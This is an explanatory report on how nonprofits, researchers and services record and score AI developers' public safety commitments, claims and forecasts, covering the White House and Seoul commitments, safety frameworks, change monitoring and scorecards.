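# Tracking what AI developers promise and claim: methods, reliability and effects

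## What counts as a commitment, and what does a record of one contain?

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, make many public statements about their models' safety. They promise to test new models before release, describe the tests they have run, and predict what their systems will be able to do in a few years. Most of the promises began as voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them and no official body to check them. Nonprofits and academics have taken on some of the checking. Their basic tool is the tracker, a maintained record of statements with the source and current status of each.

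### Commitments, claims and forecasts

A commitment is a public statement that binds its maker to do, or not do, something in future. Shortly before an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published an account of its voluntary commitments, in which it promised to describe the safeguards for its deep research tool "in a system card before we expand access". A system card is a developer's report on a system's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI would have broken this commitment if it had given more users access to the tool before publishing the system card.

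A claim is a statement of fact about a developer's models or practices that is true or false on the day the developer makes it. On the same page, OpenAI claimed to have published system cards for five frontier models since May 2024: GPT-4o, o1, Sora, Operator and o3-mini. Anyone can check whether the five cards exist and when they were published, and one missing card would make the claim false. OpenAI also listed an internal governance structure to uphold its procedural commitments, but outsiders have much less evidence for checking that.

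A forecast states what will happen by some date without promising to make it happen. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones from 2028. If AI had made no discoveries in 2026, the first forecast would have been wrong, but OpenAI would not have broken a promise. A forecast can also be too low. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These findings seem more than "very small", so the forecast was correct as a minimum but underestimated how far AI would get.

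Many statements don't fit neatly into one kind. In the joint statement on cryptography, the two companies also write that they "are aggressively bringing forward" the date for moving their own systems to newer encryption standards, to the first half of 2027. The sentence contains neither "will" nor "commit", so a strict reader could classify it as a claim about current plans. But the action is within the companies' control and has a date, so it is more useful to record it as a commitment, with a note on the wording.

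Goals are harder to classify. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That month it announced that it had reached the goal and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The original goal was somewhere between a commitment and a forecast. OpenAI's statement that it met the goal is a claim, and it depends on the company's own measurements and its definition of an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

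### Where the commitments come from

The first large set dates from 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. In summary, the companies commit to:

1. red-team their models, meaning attack them deliberately to find dangerous behaviour, with both internal and external testers;
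2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft and insider threats;
4. reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
5. give users a way to recognise AI-generated audio and visual content;
6. report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
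7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The companies intended these commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

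The wording of the White House commitments changed between July and September 2023. In the July version, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Those clauses did not apply to a company's new best model if a rival already had a stronger one. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares a new model with the most advanced model of the company making the commitment, so the clauses cover any signatory's model that surpasses its own previous best. It also requires red-teaming and information sharing to be consistent with companies' "contractual obligations", which companies have some power to shape, and testers need to cover the listed dangers only where relevant to the model. Anyone who checks Meta or Inflection against "the White House commitments" therefore has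 to say which version they mean.

Neither version is easy to check. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies promised red-teaming without saying how the results would affect the decision to release a model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found no criteria in the text that could be clearly judged met or unmet, so they had to write their own. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a verbatim excerpt. The seventh commitment, for example, became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. That question is narrower than the original commitment, but someone still has to decide what "empowers" means.

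The second set came from the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The full text, held in AGORA's online archive of AI governance documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories agree to assess risks across a model's life (I), set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable (II), explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds (III), and set out what they will do if a model reaches them (IV). In the extreme case they commit not to develop or deploy the model.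 The remaining paragraphs cover continued investment in the ability to do these things (V), internal accountability (VI), public transparency (VII) and the role of outsiders (VIII).

The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices that matches the eight White House commitments almost item by item. Companies that had not signed the White House commitments, including xAI and Mistral AI, therefore took on much of the same list.

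The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris, to show how they had met these commitments. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework illustrates how these policies usually work. It defines a "High" level of biological capability, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches this level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

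Twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development. The strength of the wording varies widely. Meta writes that it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which is hardly a commitment. Some frameworks now have legal force because California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

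### The fields of a record

A usable record quotes the exact words, since a paraphrase can easily change "may" to "will". It names the speaker and the capacity in which they spoke, because a company's signature binds the company but an executive's remark in an interview may bind nobody. It also gives the date and document version to show which text was in force, since new versions can appear in quick succession. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later. The record also needs an archived copy, because companies often remove documents from their websites, as Wang and colleagues found.

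The next fields hold the condition under which the commitment applies, the deadline, and the test of fulfilment, which is the evidence that would show whether the developer kept the commitment. Whoever fills in the record should ideally write the test before looking at what the developer did. The last field holds the verdict.

The table below shows these fields for one Seoul commitment, the promise to publish a safety framework, as it applied to Mistral AI. Some details come from three further sources. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official page and includes its update history. A statement from the Paris summit by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) gives the summit's dates, 10 and 11 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which signatories had published a framework and which had not.

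| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | Signatories will publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France" |
| Speaker and capacity | Mistral AI, as a corporate signatory to a text that two governments announced |
| Date | 21 May 2024 |
| Document version | First version; the UK government later added signatories (last update 7 February 2025) |
| Archived copy | AGORA's plain-text copy of 22 September 2024 |
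| Condition | Covers "frontier AI" only: general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones |
| Deadline | 10 February 2025, the summit's first day |
| Test of fulfilment | A public document in which Mistral AI sets thresholds for severe risks and explains what it will do if a model reaches them |
| Verdict | Broken at the deadline; still no framework in METR's count of December 2025 |

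Several entries required a judgment. The signatories named a summit without giving a calendar date, so 10 February is an interpretation, though a day's difference doesn't matter for Mistral AI. The archived copy is unofficial, may lack footnotes, and dates from four months after the announcement. A copy from May 2024 would be better. The condition is also disputable, because a signatory could argue that none of its models was advanced enough to count as frontier AI.

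The count of companies that kept their commitment depends most on the test used. IBM, which is on METR's list, had summarised its existing governance practices but had not published a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, and xAI had published a draft. OpenAI's framework dated from before the Seoul summit, so the company could meet the deadline without writing anything new. Most of these would pass a lenient test. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, used a strict test that required every component of the Seoul text. According to a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), ten of the sixteen signatories failed it, including Meta, which had published a framework.

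For the verdict itself, a workable set of rules comes from research on another kind of corporate promise. Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, compared what companies wrote before first selling shares to the public with what they reported in later years. Their five outcomes carry over to AI developers with small changes of name:

| Verdict | When it applies |
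|---|---|
| Kept | Evidence shows that the developer did what it promised, in full and by any deadline |
| Partly kept | Evidence shows that the developer did some of it by the date of the assessment |
| Broken | Sufficient evidence shows that the developer did not do it by the deadline or the date of the assessment |
| Abandoned | Evidence shows that the developer withdrew or contradicted the commitment |
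| Undetermined | The evidence is too thin, time remains, or nobody could assess the commitment as worded |

Under these rules, a promise does not count as broken just because evidence is lacking, or before its deadline has passed, so "undetermined" is likely to be a common verdict. Human annotators in the study by Kannan and colleagues gave the equivalent label to 29.7% of 1,000 statements and judged only 3.1% undelivered. Vague wording is part of the reason. The researchers distinguish directly verifiable statements (such as a product launch in a named country by a named quarter), indirectly verifiable ones (such as an aim to expand abroad), and aspirations with no clear external check. The White House commitment to help address society's greatest challenges is close to an aspiration.

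Each verdict also needs a date. xAI had published only a draft when METR compiled its list, so "partly kept" was a fair verdict then. By December 2025, METR counted xAI among the twelve developers with a published framework. The record should keep both entries, because overwriting the earlier one would hide the delay.

### Keeping a promise and behaving safely

A weak promise is easy to keep. Under the Seoul text, signatories commit to hold back a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors". A company that sets them very high may never have to hold back a model, so its record will show no breach. A more cautious company with low thresholds might cross one, respond a little late and be recorded as breaking its commitment, even though it exposed the public to less risk than the first company did.

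This is why some assessors grade the content of the promises separately from compliance with them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and the best earned about a third of the available marks. A developer could follow such a framework fully and still leave most criteria unmet. The frameworks have since grown fuller, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that they have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions.

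Developers can also revise a promise to make it easier to keep. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The Seoul text allows signatories to change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. A developer can therefore drop a commitment from its own framework and still keep its Seoul commitment, so a tracker needs a separate record for each. If the tracker checks conduct only against the newest version, a developer's record may improve simply because the developer now promises less.

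A broken promise is not always dangerous. A company that published a sound framework a month after the Paris summit would have missed its deadline but done little harm.

### Precision, recall and F1

Before anyone can judge commitments, someone has to find them in long documents, where they are scattered among claims, forecasts and description. This step is called extraction, and researchers increasingly use language models for it. Three numbers describe how well a system extracts commitments.

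Suppose a safety framework contains 20 commitments. A program returns 30 passages, of which 15 really are commitments. Its precision, the share of returned items that are correct, is 15/30, or 0.50. Its recall, the share of the correct items that it found, is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

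The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, which keeps a program from scoring well by returning every sentence. If 20 of the framework's 400 sentences are commitments, a program that returns all 400 has a recall of 1 but a precision of 20/400, or 0.05. An ordinary average would be 0.53, whereas F1 is about 0.10.

F1 weights both kinds of error equally, but they may not be equally bad for a tracker. A wrongly returned passage takes up a reviewer's time or, if nobody reviews it, results in the tracker attributing a promise to a developer that never made it. A missed commitment is absent from the tracker, so nobody using it will notice if the developer breaks that commitment.

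Researchers often multiply all three numbers by 100. On that scale, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1 of the ten models that Kannan and colleagues tested on share-offering documents, at 27.60, with a precision of 17.48 and a recall of 65.61. It found about two thirds of the statements that human annotators had marked, but more than four in five of the passages it returned were wrong.

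## Who keeps records of what AI developers say, and how?

In late 2026, a few small nonprofits, some volunteers and at least one company keep records of what AI developers say. No single record covers everything developers publish, let alone everything they say. Some track safety policies, others track terms of service or test reports, and a few collect chief executives' remarks. Software detects many of the changes, but people still do most of the interpreting.

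### Safety policies and test results

The Midas Project runs Watchtower, a public dashboard that lists changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Software looks for changes, and staff write the analyses. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spring 2026 article for the project's newsletter, Gallagher sorts recent cases by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. Staff also question the companies directly. When Google released an upgraded model in February 2026, they asked whether the company had published new risk evaluations, and Gallagher reports the spokesperson's answers alongside the criticism.

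The Midas Project accepts no money from the companies it monitors or from their leaders, which protects its independence but rules out some of the wealthiest potential donors in the field. According to a 2024 funding request, it had one full-time employee, its founder Tyler Johnston, and had spent less than $25,000 since that summer. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Johnston had heard that some funders found the work hard to support because its adversarial nature brought legal and reputational risk. The Midas Project keeps records and also publicly presses companies to correct what it finds, so Watchtower is likely to concentrate on failures.

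Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch alone. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described it as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation. The site had a scorecard and, from 29 May 2024, a separate page of companies' commitments. Adding a promise to that page did not change a company's grade. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*, he asked readers to send him any missing commitments. He also argued that a company that identifies a good action should announce that it is taking that action and, where relevant, show that it is doing so.

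His second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis (AISafetyClaims.org), covers claims instead of commitments. He launched it in beta in 2025, after reading the companies' reports on tests for dangerous capabilities and asking whether the results supported the conclusions. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives OpenAI as one example. The company claimed that its models could not yet meaningfully help novices create biological threats. But its o3 model matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and the company did not explain what result would have changed its conclusion.

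Some of these problems show up only when someone reads two organisations' results side by side. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24% on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and that the previous model scored 21%. METR had earlier reported a score of 51% for that previous model. Anthropic blamed differences in infrastructure and warned that the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic had not got the best performance out of its models, though he had not investigated how METR reported its results. If he was right, the 24% score is weak evidence about what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do. A program comparing successive versions of Anthropic's report would not have found the discrepancy, because the 51% score was in METR's work.

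AI Lab Watch's later post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. The post said this "should be easy", while better testing or real accountability would take more resources.

METR's list of safety frameworks is narrower than any of these and does not assess whether developers comply with them, but it is useful for correcting other trackers. In *All of tylerjohnston's Comments + Replies*, on the forum LessWrong, Johnston announced the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which grades companies on the promises they made at the Seoul summit. Another user, Ryan Greenblatt, pointed to METR's list and noted that the tracker had missed xAI's policy, which he had also found hard to find. He noticed too that the Google DeepMind entry did not reflect an update to the company's framework, so the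 tracker was out of date on the day it launched.

### Terms of service and executives' statements

Open Terms Archive saves successive versions of online services' terms for users. Its generative AI collection covers 56 documents from 12 services, and its software has checked them twice a day since 11 November 2025 from a server in Bremen. The University of Bremen's Platform Governance Archive reuses the data for long-term research. The collection covers how providers regulate the use of their products, so it is useful for finding out when a company began to forbid a certain use, but less useful for checking whether a company tested a model before release.

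ConductAtlas, a commercial service, covers far more. In October 2026 it listed 59 AI platforms and 9,467 provisions, which are individual clauses it had extracted from the platforms' documents. Anyone can read the archive for free, and paying customers receive alerts. It advertises coverage of safety frameworks, but the totals on its front page are for topics such as data collection (619 provisions), the use of customers' data for training (130) and mandatory arbitration (102). It listed one document for Google DeepMind and had extracted no provisions from it. The emphasis probably reflects the likely customers, businesses that rely on an AI supplier and need to know when the contract changes.

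Executives' statements are harder to collect because they are scattered across interviews, hearings and posts. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, pairs executives' statements with their companies' actions. It has four pairs for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and five for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, one of which is a duplicate. The pairs are of very different kinds. One contrasts a statement that Anthropic will not work to advance the state of the art with its release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it advertised as raising "the industry bar for intelligence". If Anthropic made that promise in those terms, the release is evidence that it broke the promise. Another contrasts Altman's warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later view that it will change the world less than people think. That is a change of forecast, which is not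 dishonest.

Most of the entries are undated paraphrases, but a usable record needs exact words and dates. The OpenAI Files, which The Midas Project released with another watchdog in June 2025, are better documented. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) mentions hundreds of sources. Both collections select for contradictions and leave out kept promises, so they can show that an executive went back on a particular statement, but not how often executives keep their word.

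### How change monitoring works

A change-monitoring program fetches a list of web pages on a schedule, saves a copy of each and compares it with earlier copies. Johnston used changedetection.io, an open-source program, and OpenAI's site regularly refused him access or asked him to prove he was human, while the sites of Google, Meta and Anthropic did not. Another LessWrong user then fetched 548 OpenAI pages from an ordinary home connection without being blocked, and suggested that OpenAI might block addresses belonging to data centres, where Johnston ran his program. Johnston did not think that OpenAI was trying to stop people from tracking its changes. A blocked program can't detect changes, so a tracker has to record failed fetches separately from unchanged pages. ConductAtlas does something similar by marking some platforms as "monitoring pending", a label that applied to five of its 59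 platforms in October 2026.

Next, the program strips out menus, styling and advertisements to leave the text, and compares that text with the last saved copy. Many of the differences it finds are trivial. Two versions of a page on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the part of its website about its safety practices, illustrate this. The page describes how the company is meeting its voluntary commitments. Anthropic dated one version 28 August 2025 and Anthropic dated the other 23 July 2026. A comparison of their openings gives the following:

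| Part of the page | August 2025 | July 2026 | What a tracker should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing and punctuation | Doubled spaces in the extracted text; a dot replaces one apostrophe | Normal | Discard |
| Date line | 28 August 2025 | 23 July 2026 | Save as the version date, without an alert |
| Introduction | Same words | Same words | Nothing |
| First policy heading | "Responsible Scaling Policy" | "Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework" | Send to a person |

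A program can discard the first difference with a simple rule, such as treating any run of spaces as one, but interpreting the new heading takes someone who knows the subject. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53, and it is thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy but legally binding. The four added words therefore refer to a second set of rules with a different legal status. A model given only the two headings might reasonably classify the change as a minor update.

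How often the program checks also affects how precisely it can date an edit. These two copies are almost eleven months apart, so on their own they show only that the new heading was added sometime in between. Gallagher narrows this down by reporting that Anthropic published the second framework shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Checking twice a day would have dated the edit to within about twelve hours.

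After the trivial differences are removed, a person or a model judges which of the remaining changes matter. ConductAtlas labels changes "medium" or "high", and its recent entries suggest that these labels are rough. It gave a "medium" rating when Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, removed an explicit statement that it does not sell or share personal data for certain kinds of advertising. It gave the same rating when LlamaIndex, another software company, added a section on how it handles data from Google Workspace. Anyone tracking safety promises would want to separate these two kinds of edit, because customers may have relied on the claim that Cursor removed. They could start by giving deletions more weight than additions.

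The last step is to publish the change with both versions, so that readers can check the tracker's interpretation. Readers need both even when the edit is an improvement. OpenAI's first system card for o1 lacked evaluation results from o1 itself. OpenAI later added results from a nearly final version and acknowledged that its red-teamers had tested a different version from the one it released. Johnston recorded the change and credited the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz with first writing about the problem. Somebody who read only the corrected card would not learn that the card was incomplete when OpenAI released the model.

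### The White House commitments on Anthropic's website

In early 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed from its Transparency Hub some commitments it made in 2023 under the Biden administration. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* lists two of them, a pledge to share information about managing AI risks with industry and government and a pledge to research bias and discrimination. The hub still included Biden-era commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse images. Anthropic had not announced the deletion and did not immediately reply to questions about it.

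Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

The comparison proved that the text was gone, but not that Anthropic had stopped doing what the text described. The deletion also didn't cancel the promises, which remained in the White House's own document. A careful tracker would therefore record Clark's statement and the date of the removal, but leave the verdict on each commitment unchanged. Marking the commitments "abandoned" would have been wrong, because Clark had said that Anthropic still stood by them.

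By August 2025, Anthropic was describing its work on voluntary commitments by theme, on the grounds that the frameworks overlap. This is reasonable and perhaps easier for most readers, but someone who wants to check one of the eight White House commitments now has to work out which themes cover it, if any do. A saved copy of the older list makes it possible to check each commitment.

### What page monitoring misses

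A page monitor would not find Clark's reply, because it was not an edit to the company's website. It would also not capture statements made in interviews and talks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is important evidence about how Anthropic regards its promises, and Gallagher had to take it from the magazine. Social media posts can also contain commitments, and their authors can delete them within minutes.

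Private assurances leave even less of a record. Outsiders usually learn of them from leaks, former employees or court cases, if at all. ControlAI's page, for example, includes Altman telling shareholders that OpenAI was considering becoming a for-profit company. The OpenAI Files also draw on insiders' accounts. Companies sometimes make new claims when asked questions. When the Midas Project asked about the upgraded Google model, a spokesperson replied that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Emailed claims like this become public only if the recipient publishes them.

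A monitoring program can detect that a page has disappeared only if it saved the page first. It can't track documents that a company deletes before anyone adds them to the program's list, or documents that nobody has found, like the xAI policy that the Seoul tracker missed.

Missed deadlines are less obvious. On 10 February 2025, xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated safety policy within three months, but it did not publish a fuller version until August. The page had not changed when the three months ran out in May, so a program that reports changes would have missed the lapse. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* includes it because Stein-Perlman had read the sentence and remembered the date. A tracker can catch missed deadlines reliably by putting every deadline in a calendar and having someone check when it arrives.

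Page monitoring misses changes that companies make to their models' behaviour without editing any document. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tests models and tracks over time which of more than 400 social issues lead to refusals. The researchers applied it to GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's moderation service and DeepSeek, the last in both English and Chinese. They found evidence that it can detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones. A shift in refusals could also be a side effect of retraining, so the method is better at detecting a change than at showing what the company decided.

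### Keeping the records going

Many of these records do not last. When Stein-Perlman opened the commitments page in May 2024, he intended to keep it up to date. According to a later notice on his home page, he stopped maintaining the site as of September 2025, about sixteen months after the page opened, and might return or hand it to someone else. Developers' commitments have continued to change since then. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic dropped its central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Without a notice like Stein-Perlman's, readers could easily mistake an abandoned tracker for a current one in which nothing has happened.

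Larger projects have the same trouble. *Generative AI Contrib*, an earlier Open Terms Archive collection, covered 141 documents from 48 services. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, created it to study how AI services' terms responded to draft regulation. Tracking began in September 2023, and volunteers took over when the research project finished. It stopped on 1 December 2025, three weeks after the newer collection began. The newer collection covers a quarter as many services but follows more documents for each, between four and five on average compared with about three. A smaller collection is probably easier to maintain, because every redesign of a website can break the program that reads it. Open Terms Archive lists restoring failing documents among the ways volunteers can help.

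ControlAI's page has stayed online without much revision, and its company valuations are out of date. It values OpenAI at $80 billion, whereas Gallagher put the figure at $730 billion in spring 2026. It values Anthropic at $18.4 billion, which is less than the annual revenue Gallagher reports the company was approaching. The valuations don't affect the page's argument, but they make it hard to know whether anyone has checked the other entries recently.

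Using a language model to write the pages seems an obvious way to reduce the work, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk and related subjects, partly did this. Its page on the behaviour of AI companies gathers indicators of their safety practices and of whether they honour their public commitments. The wiki also brought together several scorecards made by others. It has not been actively maintained since May 2026.

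A large language model wrote at least part of Longterm Wiki, whose page data include a field called "llmSummary" for model-written summaries. This doesn't establish who wrote the main text, but some of the errors look like the work of software that matched words without checking what they meant. The page on AI companies' behaviour lists its "official website" as mygreenlab.org, which belongs to a nonprofit that promotes sustainability in scientific laboratories. *Solution Cruxes*, a page about the main uncertainties in choosing how to make AI safer, lists the Merriam-Webster dictionary's site. Neither topic has an official website, so both fields should have been left blank.

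The summary of *Solution Cruxes* has a problem that readers are less likely to notice than those mistakes. It reports that "25-40% believe AI detection can match generation" without identifying who believes it, and that Anthropic's grade for its safety policy fell from 2.2 to 1.9 without naming the grader. The numbers may be right, but a reader would have to find the original source to know what they measure. A tracker that copied the grade from the wiki would also leave out who gave it.

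Software has made it cheap to save copies and find differences, and ConductAtlas was still adding entries in October 2026. ConductAtlas can charge businesses for alerts about their suppliers' terms, but safety promises have no obvious paying customers, and the people who judge them depend on donations or work unpaid. In 2024, the Midas Project had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants. Johnston estimated that it could continue for about a year at its current size, and preferred closing it to running it at that size indefinitely. It was still publishing in 2026. A tracker that depends on so few people should show when someone last checked each entry and let others download the whole record, so that a successor does not have to start again.

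## How are developers scored against their promises, and why do the scores differ?

A scorecard grades developers against common criteria at one date. Four scorecards have graded Anthropic since the start of 2025: 80% on the White House commitments, a B- on the Seoul commitments, 34% for its safety framework and a C+ for its safety practices overall. Anthropic came first or second in all four, and the scorecards rank developers in mostly the same order. The grades differ mainly because the scorecards measure different things on different scales.

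### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments on their 30 yes-or-no indicators, each with a written criterion. To earn the point for internal red-teaming, for instance, a company has to distinguish internal from external testing and show that its internal tests cover misuse, societal risks and national security. Salesforce had run 19 internal exercises but got no point because it had not shown publicly that they covered these areas. The method resembles that of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers' openness on 100 indicators.

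OpenAI had the highest score. Its points were as follows:

| Commitment | Points | What OpenAI missed |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | Limitations; appropriate uses |
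| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | Empowering trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| Total | 25 of 30 | |

A score of 25 out of 30 points is 83%. The sixteen companies averaged 52%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies got zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 39% for the other ten companies. Membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, which explains only a small part of that gap.

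Two of the four researchers scored every item independently, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items (75.6%), and all four discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems a little generous. If both scorers awarded points at about the rate in the final results, they would have agreed on half the items by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.5, which most researchers would call moderate. The ambiguous wording of the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

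Wang and colleagues accepted only public evidence, so companies could not earn points by answering questions privately. An earlier article in MIT Technology Review had relied on brief replies from six of the first seven signatories. The researchers read the companies' published accounts of how they had kept their commitments, and rejected some of them. Meta counted publishing material about its models as information sharing, but the researchers wanted to see information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

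The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did things that worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Meta's score of 67% therefore means that the researchers found evidence of 20 of the 30 steps, not that Meta kept two thirds of its promises.

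Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. Its discussion of the results gives Anthropic 83%, the same as OpenAI, but Anthropic's itemised scores add up to 24 of 30, or 80%. The weight-security figures depend on how Palantir is scored. Palantir, which does not develop frontier models as far as the researchers know, gets all three weight-security points by default in the itemised scores, but the headline results evidently count it as zero. With the default points, the average weight-security score would be 23% instead of 17%, and ten companies would score zero instead of eleven.

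### Letter grades for the Seoul commitments

For its Seoul Commitment Tracker, the Midas Project gave the sixteen original signatories letter grades on five components of their promises. According to the press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, Anthropic's B- was the highest grade and six organisations got an F. Six original signatories were also missing from METR's list of published frameworks shortly after the deadline: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These were probably the six that got Fs, though the press release does not name them.

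Ten signatories failed the tracker's strict test. If they included all six without a framework, then four companies that had published a framework also failed, Meta and xAI among them. The other six companies fulfilled every component but got no higher than a B-, so the grade must reflect the quality of the policy as well as whether it exists. When Johnston launched the tracker, he called the grades one opinionated take on the quality of the commitments as written and, where he had evidence, as implemented. He asked readers not to take them too seriously.

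Johnston reasonably doubted that a policy with a get-out clause fulfils a commitment. In its framework, Meta promised certain security protections only as far as was "commercially practicable", and Google said in its own that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. A more lenient grader could reply that the Seoul text required a framework and that both companies had published one.

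The press release lists vague risk thresholds as a weakness of every company's policy, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. Readers can't easily tell from a single letter grade how much a company was marked down for vagueness and how much for leaving out a component. A company that wants to improve its grade needs to know this, as does a journalist who wants to report that the company broke a promise.

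### Sixty-five criteria for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, measures how much companies have promised, not whether they keep their promises. Its six authors all worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also publishes ratings of developers' frameworks. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so anyone who disagrees with a score can check the text it was based on.

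Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their risk management. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

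| Dimension | Best practice from all twelve combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

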